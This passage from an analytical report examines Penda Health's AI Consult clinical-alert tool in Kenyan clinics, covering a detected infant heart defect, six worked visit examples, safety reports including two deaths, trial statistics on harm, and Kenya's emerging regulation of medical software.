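"That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri told NPR. "That child would have just gone home." Her account is the only evidence for this. She knows her own habits best, and she deserves credit for admitting a near miss to a reporter. But she was speaking months later, after learning that the boy had a defect, about a decision she never had to make. People in that position tend to give too much weight to whatever changed their minds.

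Her account is believable, at least for that day. A busy clinician who has diagnosed a cold has little reason to examine the heart closely. She might have listened to the boy's chest for pneumonia and noticed the murmur, but it is easy to miss a murmur when listening for something else, especially if the baby is crying or breathing fast.

The defect might have been found later anyway. The boy might have come back with another infection, and a different clinician might have listened to his heart. He might also have had a routine check when he came for a vaccination. AI Consult would probably not have helped at that check, because clinicians generally don't type notes during routine well-baby visits, which is why Korom and colleagues left them out of their study. If the defect was large, he would probably have started to feed badly or gain too little weight, and his parents would have brought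 him back.

According to Karatza and colleagues, the routine newborn examination misses more than half of the babies whose heart defects are found in infancy, and the six-week examination misses more than a third. The boy was past both ages, so either he never had these examinations, nobody found the defect, or someone found it and Njeri never heard.

Doctors can miss heart defects at later visits too. *Delayed diagnosis in children with congenital heart disease* (Murni, Wirawan and colleagues, 2021) studied 838 children newly diagnosed with heart defects at one hospital in Indonesia. Their median age was 2.9 years, and 61% had received the diagnosis late. The most common cause of delay was a doctor's failure to diagnose the defect sooner, according to *Missed or Delayed Diagnosis of Heart Disease by the General Pediatrician*. Some children are not diagnosed until they reach school age, and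 *Global prevalence of congenital heart disease in school-age children* pools nine studies of such cases.

The alert probably brought the diagnosis forward, perhaps by a few weeks, perhaps by several years. How much that matters depends on the defect. A large hole would have become apparent sooner, but it also leaves less time before the damage is permanent. A small one could have gone undiagnosed for years without harm.

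Penda could test part of Njeri's claim with records it already has. The shadow-mode records from the rollout study should include alerts about fast pulses in infants. Researchers could check whether clinicians who saw such alerts recorded a heart examination or referred the baby more often than clinicians who didn't see them. About 5% of the patients in the Agweyu and colleagues trial were under one year old. If the rollout study had the same share, it included about 2,100 visits by infants, which should be enough to show a large difference in examinations. At three defects per 1,000, however, there would be only about six across both groups, too few to compare how many each group found. The trial was even less able to measure this, with 491 infants and 14 days of follow-up.

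### Treatment in Kenya

An early diagnosis helps most if treatment follows, and in Kenya it often doesn't. Jivanji and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 5,000 Kenyan children a year needed surgery for a heart defect. The country's hospitals performed 120 to 150 open-heart operations, plus a similar number of repairs through a catheter (a thin tube that doctors guide to the heart through a blood vessel). Another 50 to 100 patients went abroad. Even if each of these procedures treated a different child who needed surgery, they reached only 6% to 8% of the 5,000. Across Africa, *Spectrum of Heart Diseases in Children in a National Cardiac Referral Center* estimates that 3% of children who need heart surgery receive it.

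More recent reports suggest that the shortage continues. allAfrica's *Over 400 Children Receive Free Heart Surgery Through Nairobi Hospital Charity Fund* (2026) cites a 2025 report that Kenya had fewer than 15 heart specialists for children and only two hospitals equipped to perform open-heart surgery on them. The charity fund took years to reach 400 children. Nabiswa's *High cost of heart surgery leaves Kenyan children at risk* puts the price of treatment at 500,000 to 4 million shillings (roughly $3,800 to $31,000). Public health insurance has covered part of the cost of heart procedures since 2016, but a low-income family may still be unable to afford the rest.

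The boy has already seen a specialist and started treatment, which many children with heart defects in the region never do. If his family is from Nairobi, he also lives close to where most of Kenya's heart operations take place. NPR doesn't say whether he was insured, but patients with insurance made a little over half of the visits in the rollout study.

If he needs surgery, finding the defect at four months may matter more in Kenya than in a richer country, because his family may need a long time to raise the money or find a charity. Starting early makes it more likely that surgery can still help him once they do. *Cardiovascular Diseases in Sub-Saharan Africa Compared to High-Income Countries* describes 534 patients with heart defects at a referral centre in Mozambique. By the time they were diagnosed, 29% had complications. Of those who needed surgery, only 41% could have it. Severe lung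 damage and malnutrition were among the reasons the others could not.

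## Six other published visits and what the alerts changed

An appendix to the preprint by Korom and colleagues contains the records of six visits to Penda's clinics. Each record has the clinician's original note, one response from AI Consult and the revised note. Three of the responses are red, two are yellow and one is green. The red and yellow alerts helped by pointing out a finding already in the record, prompting the clinician to gather missing information, or flagging a problem with a drug. The alert about the infant's heart was of the second kind, since it prompted Njeri to listen for something nobody had recorded.

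Korom and colleagues chose these visits to illustrate the tool, so the advice is, as expected, mostly good. But the records include vital signs, examination findings and test results, which the boy's story lacks. They also show several problems not covered by the printed alerts.

### Findings already in the record

A child of two and a half had vomited four times but had no fever, cough or diarrhoea. The clinician noted that the child was not pale, then ordered a blood count and a rapid test for group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. The strep test was negative. The blood count showed that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, was 9.9 grams per decilitre. The World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia at this age is 11, and somewhat higher at Nairobi's altitude. The red blood cells were also very small, with a mean corpuscular volume (MCV), or average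 size, of 58.3 femtolitres, while a healthy two-year-old's is usually at least 70. The clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis but not the anaemia.

Penda's prompt includes an instruction to flag this kind of omission. AI Consult showed a red alert, with advice to investigate causes such as iron deficiency and to include anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia and "emesis, unspecified" (vomiting) to the diagnoses.

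The alert was useful because a lasting shortage of iron can slow a toddler's development and is easy to miss in a child who has come in for something else. Checking for pallor doesn't reliably detect anaemia this mild. The result was already in the record, but the clinician was looking for the cause of the vomiting and apparently didn't act on the rest of the blood count.

However, the alert did not change the main diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, which looks wrong. The child had no fever and a negative strep test. The clinician described the throat as inflamed but "non exudative, non erythematous", meaning without pus or redness. Little in the record points to a bacterial infection. OpenAI uses the same visit as the main example on its web page, where the final list of diagnoses also includes "Group A Strep pharyngitis score <2". A score that low makes strep throat unlikely, so the final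 record contains both a bacterial throat infection and evidence against the most common bacterial cause. OpenAI's version leaves out the examination notes, so readers can't see how weak the evidence for tonsillitis was.

The new diagnosis also went further than the evidence. Thalassaemia, an inherited condition that iron doesn't correct, can also cause small red cells. A rule of thumb called the Mentzer index divides the MCV by the number of red cells in millions per microlitre. A result above 13 suggests iron deficiency, and one below 13 suggests mild thalassaemia. This child's result is about 11 (58.3 divided by 5.26). The index is often wrong, and a child can have both conditions, so a clinician might reasonably prescribe iron and repeat the blood count a month later. But the printed record shows no iron tests, iron treatment or follow-up appointment, any of which would matter more to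 the child than the added diagnosis.

Agweyu and colleagues describe a very similar case in their study of version 1 of the tool. A clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only acute rhinitis, an inflamed lining of the nose. The model flagged anaemia with small red cells in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency as a possible cause. The clinician added this to the record. Blood counts suit the tool because the results are numbers with well-known normal ranges, and the model checks all of them even when the clinic is busy.

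In another case from the same study, a child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, and the original notes contained no bowel-related diagnosis. The model flagged long-standing soiling and possible constipation. Soiling can be a confusing sign of constipation because it happens when loose stool leaks around the blockage in a badly constipated child. This is called encopresis, and parents often mistake it for diarrhoea or bad behaviour. The clinician examined the child's anus, diagnosed encopresis, prescribed laxatives and gave advice on diet and a regular toilet routine.

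Of the published successes other than the boy's, this one probably helped the patient most. The child left with an explanation and a full treatment plan for a problem that can cause years of embarrassment. But the clinician had asked for the advice, as in every version 1 case.

Checking recorded findings can also raise false alarms. In some version 1 visits, the model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air contains less oxygen, and the physicians who reviewed the records considered this a misreading. A clinician who acted on the flag might have sent a healthy patient for unnecessary tests.

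### Information the clinician had not gathered

A ten-month-old had mouth sores and loose stools. The clinician found oral thrush, a yeast infection that had already been treated for two days, and recorded that the baby was drinking well and had no sunken eyes or other signs of dehydration. The model returned a yellow alert because the clinician hadn't recorded how often the baby was passing stools or how much. Those details matter because diarrhoea can dehydrate a baby within hours. The clinician then added that the stools came every four to six hours, in small amounts, and were not watery.

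The question was reasonable, and the answer was reassuring but probably changed little, since the examination had already found no dehydration. The clinician may have asked the mother after seeing the alert, or may have already known the answer and not typed it. The alert also did not flag a contradiction in the notes, which describe a three-day history of loose stools that "started yesterday". Three days of diarrhoea would worry a clinician more than one day would, and the revised note still contains both versions.

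The other yellow alert concerned a 30-year-old woman with three days of vaginal itching, odorless white discharge and back pain. Her clinician had ordered only a urine test. The model suggested a vaginal swab for microscopy, culture and sensitivity, in which a laboratory examines the sample under a microscope, grows any microbes in it and tests which drugs kill them. The clinician added a swab with a Gram stain, a dye that makes bacteria and yeast easier to see.

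This was a sensible compromise, because a Gram stain can give an answer the same day, while a culture usually takes days and costs more. The result would help the clinician choose between an antifungal drug for thrush and an antibiotic for bacterial vaginosis, an overgrowth of certain bacteria. But itching with a white, odourless discharge is already typical of thrush, and many clinics would treat it without a test. The advice was easy to follow at Penda, but in a clinic without a laboratory, the woman might have had to travel and pay for a test that would probably just confirm thrush. Looking at the affected area would have been cheaper, but there is no mention of this in the examination notes or the printed alert.

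The alert about the boy's pulse required much less work than these two and had a much larger effect. Listening to his heart took about a minute, cost nothing, and revealed something his parents could not have told the clinician. A request for information is most valuable when the answer is quick to get and could change what happens next. Asking for a missing detail about a baby's stools rarely meets that standard as well as examining a heart that has not been checked.

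The model can also omit the most important test. Agweyu and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Appendicitis can cause this, but so can a pregnancy outside the womb, which can rupture and kill the mother. Version 1 did not recommend a pregnancy test. The physicians considered this a major gap in reasoning, and they found such gaps in only 1.6% of responses. These gaps are particularly dangerous because a clinician who reads a long list of suggestions may assume it covers the urgent possibilities.

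### Drugs the patient did not need

A 17-month-old child came to the clinic with vomiting and returned the next day with watery diarrhoea. The vomiting had stopped, the child was still breastfeeding well, and the clinician found no dehydration. A stool sample contained mucus but no blood or visible parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis, an infection of the stomach and bowel, and prescribed oral rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. AI Consult gave a red alert for the metronidazole because nothing in the record suggested an infection that it would treat.

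The clinician removed the metronidazole. This was good care, since most diarrhoea in young children is viral and clears up without antibiotics. The drug tastes unpleasant and can cause nausea, and this child had been vomiting the day before. Unnecessary use also helps resistant bacteria spread. One stool sample can miss a parasite, so the clinician's initial caution was understandable, but the child could return if the diarrhoea continued.

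The revised note also improved the rehydration instructions. The first note prescribed one sachet of rehydration salts a day. The revised one specified 115 millilitres of the solution after every loose stool, a standard dose of ten millilitres per kilogram for a child weighing 11.5 kilograms. This is much easier for a parent to follow, and it adjusts the treatment to the child's fluid loss. The printed alert contains no dose, so the clinician may have worked it out or taken it from a later response. The alert also recommended teaching the parent which signs of dehydration to return for, but the only advice mentioned in the revised note is to continue breastfeeding.

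Descriptions of the tool often raise concerns about unneeded antibiotics. In *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, Park (2025) gives overprescribing them as an example of what prompts an alert and quotes Korom describing the tool's advice as "corrective nudges", but doesn't describe any individual patient. In the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among feverish patients, so the 17-month-old's case shouldn't be taken as typical.

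The other red alert about a prescription involved a 26-year-old man with a dry cough, a blocked nose, dizziness and fatigue. He had been working from four in the morning until midnight for two weeks. The clinician diagnosed a cold and prescribed five days of tablets combining betamethasone and dexchlorpheniramine. Betamethasone is a strong steroid that reduces inflammation but can raise blood sugar and weaken the body's response to infection. Dexchlorpheniramine is an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, which makes it a poor choice for someone who is already dizzy and sleeps less than four hours a night.

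The model recommended stopping the tablets and considering an antihistamine that causes less drowsiness, along with rest, fluids and steam inhalation. The clinician replaced the tablets with cetirizine, a milder antihistamine, and three days of xylometazoline nose drops, which shrink the swollen lining of the nose. The new prescription is clearly safer, and the drops should relieve his blocked nose. But cetirizine does little for a cold, and the man now had to pay for two medicines instead of one. Little evidence supports steam inhalation, and it can scald. The most useful advice was to rest, but the revised note doesn't show that the clinician passed it on.

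In a similar version 1 case, a clinician prescribed cetirizine to a two-year-old with a cold. The model's advice led the clinician to correct the dose for the child's age. That made the prescription safer, but the child still received a drug that was unlikely to help.

### The green response

The sixth visit involved a 16-year-old with a sore throat, a temperature of 38.3°C, chills and a headache. The patient had pus on the tonsils, no cough and a positive strep test. The clinician diagnosed strep throat. The model's output matched this diagnosis and recommended penicillin or amoxicillin, the usual antibiotics for strep throat. Untreated strep throat can, in rare cases, lead to rheumatic fever, which can permanently damage the heart valves.

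Nothing in the note changed, so this visit is not a catch. As Penda intended, the tool did not interrupt a clinician who had done the right test and reached the right diagnosis. The clinician may not have seen the antibiotic advice, since the message behind a green tick opens only with a click. The evidence for a bacterial throat infection was strong in this patient and almost absent in the vomiting two-year-old, but neither printed response questioned the diagnosis.

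### Vital signs that the printed alerts did not mention

The 17-month-old with diarrhoea had a pulse of 159 beats a minute and a temperature of 37.1°C. On common reference charts, the upper limit for a child between one and two is about 140 to 150. A pulse of 159 would have been somewhat high even among the younger infants in the London study after most of the children had cooled down. This child was older and had no fever, so the pulse was probably too fast.

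The most likely explanation is that the child was crying or struggling at the time. Mild dehydration is also possible, because the child had been losing fluid for two days and the heart can speed up before the skin and eyes change. A heart problem like the boy's is much less likely. A clinician could check for all three by counting the pulse again when the child was calm and listening to the heart. Neither version of the note mentions a second count or a heart examination.

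The tool may have flagged the pulse earlier in the visit. Korom and colleagues print only one of the several responses from each visit, and this one comes from the treatment stage, when the model was mainly checking the prescription. The clinician may have left an earlier yellow alert about the pulse unopened, or opened it and found that the child was screaming. If so, the final record doesn't show it. An alert that leads to a reassuring check is useful to the patient, but the next clinician can't learn from it unless somebody writes down the result.

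Two other patients had a pulse above 100, the usual upper limit for adults and older teenagers. The woman with vaginal itching had a pulse of 102, which is barely raised and could be due to nerves. The clinician described the teenager's pulse of 112 as normal; it was high, but the fever easily explains it. Neither patient needed more than perhaps a second pulse count.

The case of the man with the cold is more worrying because his printed vital signs don't include blood pressure, one of Penda's essential measurements for adults. His dizziness and recent headache were both good reasons to measure it, and he was about to receive a steroid, which can raise it. The revised note has a better prescription but still no blood pressure reading. Again, the clinician may have seen and ignored an earlier yellow alert.

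### How much the changes were worth

All five red and yellow alerts among the preprint's examples led to a change in the notes, which is not typical. In the random sample from version 1, clinicians changed their notes because of the model's advice in only 38% of visits. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are less helpful but seldom wrong.

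The worked examples end with the revised note, and nobody has published what happened to the six patients afterwards. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better, and 39% of those in the rollout study responded. A call would reveal little in most of these cases, because the diarrhoea and the cold would probably have cleared up with either prescription, and eight days is too short to see whether treating anaemia has helped.

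Physicians in the rollout study scored each visit's history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and Korom and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as an error. To judge the changes another way, the table applies the published definitions of these scores to the five changed notes. The table's scores are estimates, and another reader could reasonably differ by a point.

| Change to the note | Category | Score before | Score after | Error corrected? |
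|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia added | Diagnosis | 2 | 2 or 3 | Doubtful |
| Stool details added | History | 3 or 4 | 4 | No, there was none |
| Vaginal swab added | Tests | 2 | 4 or 5 | Yes |
| Metronidazole removed | Treatment | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Steroid tablets replaced | Treatment | 1 or 2 | 3 | Yes |

The anaemia case scores badly because the bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record, and the scale gives a 2 to a main diagnosis that the clinical picture doesn't support. This case, OpenAI's showcase example, might therefore have counted as a diagnostic error both before and after the alert, although the change probably helped the child more than the swab helped the woman. The case of the man with the cold closely matches an example in the scale's definitions, which give a 3 to treating a cold with desloratadine, a drug much like cetirizine, because it is likely to do little good or harm.

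Ordering the swab scores well partly because the scale is lenient about unnecessary tests. A clinician who leaves out a potentially helpful test gets a 2, which counts as an error, while one who orders tests without any justification gets a 3, which doesn't. In principle, a clinician could avoid every testing error by ordering every test, so a tool that often suggests another test has an advantage on this measure. Patients would pay much of the cost, and for those without insurance, an extra swab or set of iron tests could leave less money for medicines or the journey home.

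## Patients who were harmed or nearly harmed

Penda's patient safety reports start with the harm or near miss and work back to the visit, whereas the worked examples from the rollout study end with a corrected note. Penda has run this reporting system since 2020, and staff also use it for unavoidable harm, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug. They filed 12 reports during the rollout study, two of them about patients who had died.

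### The 12 reports

Five of the reports concern visits without AI Consult and seven concern visits with it. Reviewers considered whether the clinician had made a mistake, how serious the event was, and how the tool contributed. They could assess the tool's part even for visits without AI Consult, because shadow mode had stored the tool's alerts. Korom and colleagues describe most of the cases in only a few words.

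| Group | Reports | What went wrong | Reviewers' view of AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 | Missed anaemia work-up; unsafe prescription for a newborn; high-risk chest pain in a young adult, who died | Stored red alerts might have prevented the lapse |
| Without the tool | 2 | Details missing from the record, or patient left early | Could not have helped |
| With the tool | 3 | Infant with low oxygen, who died; two cases without a published description | Alerts would probably have averted or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them |
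| With the tool | 3 | Misdiagnosis involving a child's peptic ulcer; drug unsafe in early pregnancy; missed positive *H. pylori* test | Failed to suggest a safer alternative |
| With the tool | 1 | Details missing from the record, or patient left early | Could not have helped |

Of the 12 reports, seven involved clinicians with AI Consult and five involved clinicians without it. Clinicians with the tool handled slightly more of the visits, so at equal risk the reports would split about six to six. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the tool made care more dangerous.

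A check of the text should catch the missed anaemia and the error in the newborn's prescription. The prompt specifically covers missed anaemia, and a newborn's age and medicines are in the record. Newborns clear many drugs slowly, so a drug given at a dose that suits an older baby can build up to a dangerous level. Korom and colleagues don't name the drug or say whether the newborn received it.

The young adult had chest pain and a fast pulse. The model returned several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The patient died, and it is hard to accept that Penda's system had stored these warnings and shown them to nobody. In Penda's defence, the clinician would have had no alerts before the rollout either, and nobody yet knew whether the alerts did more good than harm. Red alerts were also too common for staff to have read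 them all in time. But a future study could show both groups the alerts for a few very dangerous combinations of symptoms and withhold only the rest.

The three problems AI Consult missed are not equally worrying. The preprint's phrase "pediatric peptic-ulcer misdiagnosis" could mean that the clinician overlooked an ulcer (a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper bowel) or diagnosed one the child didn't have. Ulcers are uncommon in children and hard to tell from other causes of stomach pain, so either mistake is understandable. Missing the drug in early pregnancy is harder to excuse. Reviewers classed this case as a limitation of the tool rather than a gap in the record, so the clinician had presumably entered the pregnancy.

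The *H. pylori* case is the most surprising, because a tool that flagged a toddler's small red blood cells should easily catch a treatment plan that doesn't address a positive test. This bacterium causes many ulcers, and the usual treatment combines antibiotics with a drug that reduces stomach acid. The test result may have reached the record after the model's last check, or the model may have missed it.

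Korom and colleagues conclude that AI Consult did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. None of the reports describes advice that put a patient in new danger. But a missing alert can also cause harm if a clinician sees a green tick beside a prescription and doesn't check it again. The preprint doesn't give the colours clinicians saw in the three cases the tool missed, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

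Harmful advice reached patients' records under version 1. In their study of that version, Agweyu and colleagues describe a clinician who followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. In another visit, the clinician rejected an unsafe suggestion, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

### The infant with low oxygen

An infant came to one of Penda's clinics with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen saturation. The clinician was in the group with AI Consult. The model returned several red alerts, with advice to reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen, but the infant died.

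Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. The visit took place early in the rollout's first month (late January or February 2025), when the red pop-ups were not reliably visible and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. Many responses also arrived late. In those first weeks, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as clinicians who couldn't see them, which suggests that many alerts had no effect.

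Korom and colleagues don't report the infant's age, the oxygen reading, the cause of death, or how long after the visit the infant died. They also don't say whether the clinic gave oxygen anyway or sent the infant to a hospital. The clinician may have recognised the danger without help and still been unable to save the child.

The boy with the heart defect had a much better result than the infant, although his alert was only yellow. It reached Njeri while he was still in the clinic, and she acted on it. The infant's alerts were red, which is more urgent, but they may never have reached the clinician. Penda had put a great deal of work into deciding which problems deserved a red alert, but that work only helps if the alert appears.

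The two alerts also required different responses. Njeri needed only a stethoscope and about a minute. An infant with low oxygen needs immediate treatment and probably a hospital, so even a clinician who followed the advice would have had to arrange a transfer and keep the child stable in the meantime.

The infant's problem should have been easier to detect than the boy's, because somebody had already measured the low oxygen and typed it in, whereas nobody had yet heard the boy's murmur. A fixed rule in the medical record could flag a low oxygen reading immediately, without a language model or a wait for OpenAI's servers, and Penda had been using fixed rules for other purposes since 2019. Such a rule would be a sensible backup for the few readings that can mean a patient is in immediate danger. Penda could also have tested the alerts with a full day's traffic before relying on them in the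 clinics.

### Whether the deaths were preventable

Korom and colleagues report that both deaths were "potentially preventable with correct AI Consult use". That wording is unfair to the clinicians, because the young adult's clinician had no access to the tool and the infant's clinician may not have seen the alerts. They also write in the preprint's discussion that clinicians with the tool ignored critical alerts in some cases. This may be true of the two visits they don't describe, but their account of the infant's visit doesn't establish whether the clinician ignored the alerts.

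The reviewers knew what had happened to the patients, which makes a warning look more obvious than it was. Chest pain in a young adult usually has a minor cause, such as a strained muscle, acid reflux or anxiety, and anxiety can also cause a fast pulse. A reviewer who knows that the patient died will naturally read a note describing these symptoms as an emergency. The preprint doesn't include the infant's oxygen reading, so readers who know that the infant died may make a similar mistake by assuming the reading was alarmingly low.

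Physicians disagree about errors even when they don't know the outcome. In the rollout study, two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, although the raters had training and written examples to guide them. In the study of version 1, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. Whether a death was judged preventable could therefore depend heavily on who reviewed it.

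A red alert is also weak evidence by itself. In 45% to 50% of the visits without the tool, the model's first response for at least one part of the record was red, so twelve visits picked at random would include five or six of these on average. An alert is useful evidence only if it identified the right danger and recommended something that would have helped.

By that standard, the claim is stronger for the infant than for the young adult. Oxygen is the right immediate treatment for dangerously low oxygen, whatever the cause. The young adult's alerts recommended an examination, which might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the clinician had a 70% chance of acting on the alerts, a hospital then had a 70% chance of finding the cause in time, and treatment had a 50% chance of working. The alerts would have saved about one in four such patients (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245). The term "potentially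 preventable" would fit that death, but it would also fit if the chance were one in 50.

The reviewers' ties to AI Consult are another reason for caution. Korom and colleagues write that each event was "independently reviewed" but don't name an outside reviewer. Penda's quality team, which reviews all safety reports, also wrote the specifications for AI Consult and helped test it. Its members know the clinics and can find details that an outsider would miss, but they also have reason to hope that the tool works. A case in which a clinician overlooked a good alert reflects better on the tool than one in which the alert was wrong.

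Penda could test the judgement more fairly with the records it already has. Outside physicians who don't know the outcomes could read the 12 records mixed in with several hundred from similar patients who recovered, and mark the alerts that called for urgent action. If they marked the alerts for the two patients who died but few of the others, the case that those deaths were preventable would be much stronger. If they marked half of all the alerts, a busy clinician could hardly have known which ones to treat as emergencies.

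### How many cases the reports miss

The twelve reports, about one for every 3,300 visits, almost certainly fall far short of the true number of patients who were harmed or nearly harmed. When physicians read 1,469 visits from version 1, they judged that the clinician's original plan was certain to cause some harm in 42 of them. At that rate, the rollout study would have included about 1,100 such visits. The comparison is rough, because the version 1 clinicians had asked for a full consultation and may have done so for harder cases. Some of the harm would also have been too mild for anyone to report. But even at a tenth of that rate, the study would have included more than 100 such visits.

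In the randomised trial, staff phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit, kept trying those they couldn't reach, and learned of six deaths among about 9,700 patients. If patients in the rollout study had died at the same rate, about 25 would have died, not two. Many of those deaths would have had nothing to do with a mistake at Penda, so staff would have had no reason to report them. But without a systematic search, Penda could easily have missed some that deserved a report.

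The reports are probably worst at detecting harm from unnecessary treatment. Parents are likely to complain if a clinic sends home a baby who then gets much sicker, but less likely to complain about a drug the baby didn't need. In the rollout study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they expected. If AI Consult sometimes led clinicians to prescribe too much, few patients would have noticed, and the safety reports would not have revealed it.

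### Deaths and hospital admissions in the trial

The trial had a much better system for finding harm. Research assistants who didn't work for Penda asked about it on the follow-up calls. A study physician reviewed each suspected event with the lead investigator, and the panel of Kenyan family physicians made the final decision about its cause. The investigators had 48 hours to report any serious event to PATH, the ethics committees and an independent safety board. The board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or stopping it.

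Agweyu and colleagues report 33 serious adverse events, made up of 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. The reviewers concluded that the patients had received appropriate care and that AI Consult had not caused any of the events. Fourteen patients had a serious event in the group whose clinicians had the tool, as did 17 in the group whose clinicians didn't. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why these add up to 31 rather than 33. Perhaps two patients were admitted and later died, or two events involved patients whom the analysis excluded.

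The comparison is reassuring but very imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94), so the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of death or hospital admission to a 94% increase. Agweyu and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, so they treat it as exploratory.

The finding of no causal link also has limits. The tool was off for the comparison group, so there are no stored alerts to show whether it might have prevented any of that group's events. For patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, the paper doesn't report whether the tool missed a danger or gave a warning that the clinician ignored. Penda's reviewers considered both possibilities for the 12 safety reports, and their findings were more informative than the conclusion that no advice had caused harm.

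A standard calculation shows how much rare harm the trial could have missed. If an event never occurs in a group of *n* patients, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. The trial analysed 4,693 patients with the tool, so even if AI Consult caused a serious event in about one in 1,560 patients, there would be a 5% chance of it causing none in the trial. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 serious events. There is no evidence that the true number is near this high, but the trial can't rule it out. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have recognised every event the tool caused.

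Agweyu and colleagues also warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference between the groups is not evidence of equal safety. Their abstract is less careful and calls the tool safe. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, as saying that AI can be "integrated safely" into clinical work. The discussion is the better guide, because the trial is good evidence that AI Consult doesn't often cause serious harm within two weeks but can't show how rare such harm is.

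A larger trial could narrow the uncertainty but would take considerable resources. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two independent academics to calculate how many patients a trial would need to detect a modest reduction in deaths and hospital admissions. They found it would need more than 100,000, and PATH and its partners decided not to extend the trial.

### Who checks the tool

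Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices as well as drugs. Before the trial, it decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the researchers did not need the permission required for an experimental device. Agweyu and colleagues don't give the board's reasons. An ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission approved the trial, and every patient gave written consent after learning that clinicians might use AI. In the rollout study, which also had official approval, patients had signed only Penda's general consent form.

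The board has since changed its approach to medical software. The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published a guideline that treats software as a medical device in its own right and requires developers to keep monitoring their products after approval. The guideline's status is unclear, because Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called it a draft that same month, and Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, wrote in May that the board was still drafting the rules.

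AI Consult would probably fall under these rules. Ngugi writes that they cover AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions, and are strictest for tools directly involved in diagnosis or treatment. According to Ouma, developers would have to send the board annual updates and keep records linking each software version to its clinical results. This would address a weakness in the evidence on AI Consult, since nobody outside Penda can tell which model produced the alert about the boy's heart.

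Other requirements could be difficult for Penda to meet. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on medical devices, told The Star that developers must show that they store data in Kenya and don't share it with third parties. AI Consult sends patients' notes to OpenAI without their names, and this may or may not satisfy the board. Wairimu also wants developers to train AI tools on data from Kenyans, which Penda has not done.

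Requiring developers to monitor their tools makes sense because few have a reason to do it voluntarily. Agweyu and colleagues made this point in their study of version 1, adding that companies often update their models and that a tool's performance can change over time. The trial's phone calls and safety board were temporary. Njeri saw the boy about a year after the trial finished enrolling patients, so the trial's staff would not have been there to find out if the alert about him had been wrong and he had come to harm.

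Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that "oversight has to stay active", according to the story on Michigan Public's site. He is not against medical AI, and has helped lead a project that uses it to develop artificial limbs. But he warned against "premature celebration" in an article on the early studies of AI Consult, *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026).

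Okumu (2026), in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, also asks who is responsible when a tool fails, and argues that "the governance is a fiction" if the only answer is the clinician who used it. The infant's death supports this argument. Penda leaves every decision to its clinicians, and in the trial they kept full responsibility for their patients. It is reasonable to hold clinicians responsible for rejecting a warning they read, but not for missing one the software never displayed, because only Penda and its software supplier could have fixed that.

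Penda already selects some of its sicker patients for a phone call the day after their visit, though only about 500 people answered these calls during the rollout study. It could start by adding every infant with low oxygen and every patient with chest pain whose red alert was still unresolved at the end of the visit. A call the next day might come too late for some of them, but it could get others to a hospital. Outside physicians could review the cases that ended badly.

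## How often the alerts are right and how often clinicians follow them

For the randomised trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so, according to Agweyu and colleagues. They were neutral about 4.0%, and rated 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate.

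This is a good result for a general-purpose model that Penda steers only with written instructions, but even 4.2% amounts to many visits in a busy network of clinics. At the end of the rollout study, about 35% of visits still began with a red alert. At that rate, 140,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year would have at least one red alert, and nearly 6,000 of those would include advice that the panel would consider unsafe or inappropriate.

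The ratings don't show how many of the alerts should have been red. Advice to take a pulse that wasn't recorded is safe and appropriate for almost any patient, including one with nothing seriously wrong. A physician could approve of the advice and still think it wasn't worth interrupting the visit.

The panel reviewed only red alerts, and the alert about the infant's heart was yellow. Nobody has published a similar review of yellow alerts. They may do less harm when they are wrong, because clinicians can leave them unopened, but they may also be wrong more often, because Penda uses yellow for less clear-cut problems. The best available guide is Njeri's estimate, in the NPR story on Michigan Public's site, that about half of the recommendations help her and the rest are seldom wrong. This is only one clinician's impression, but it is consistent with the panel's ratings.

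### Advice that clinicians followed only in part

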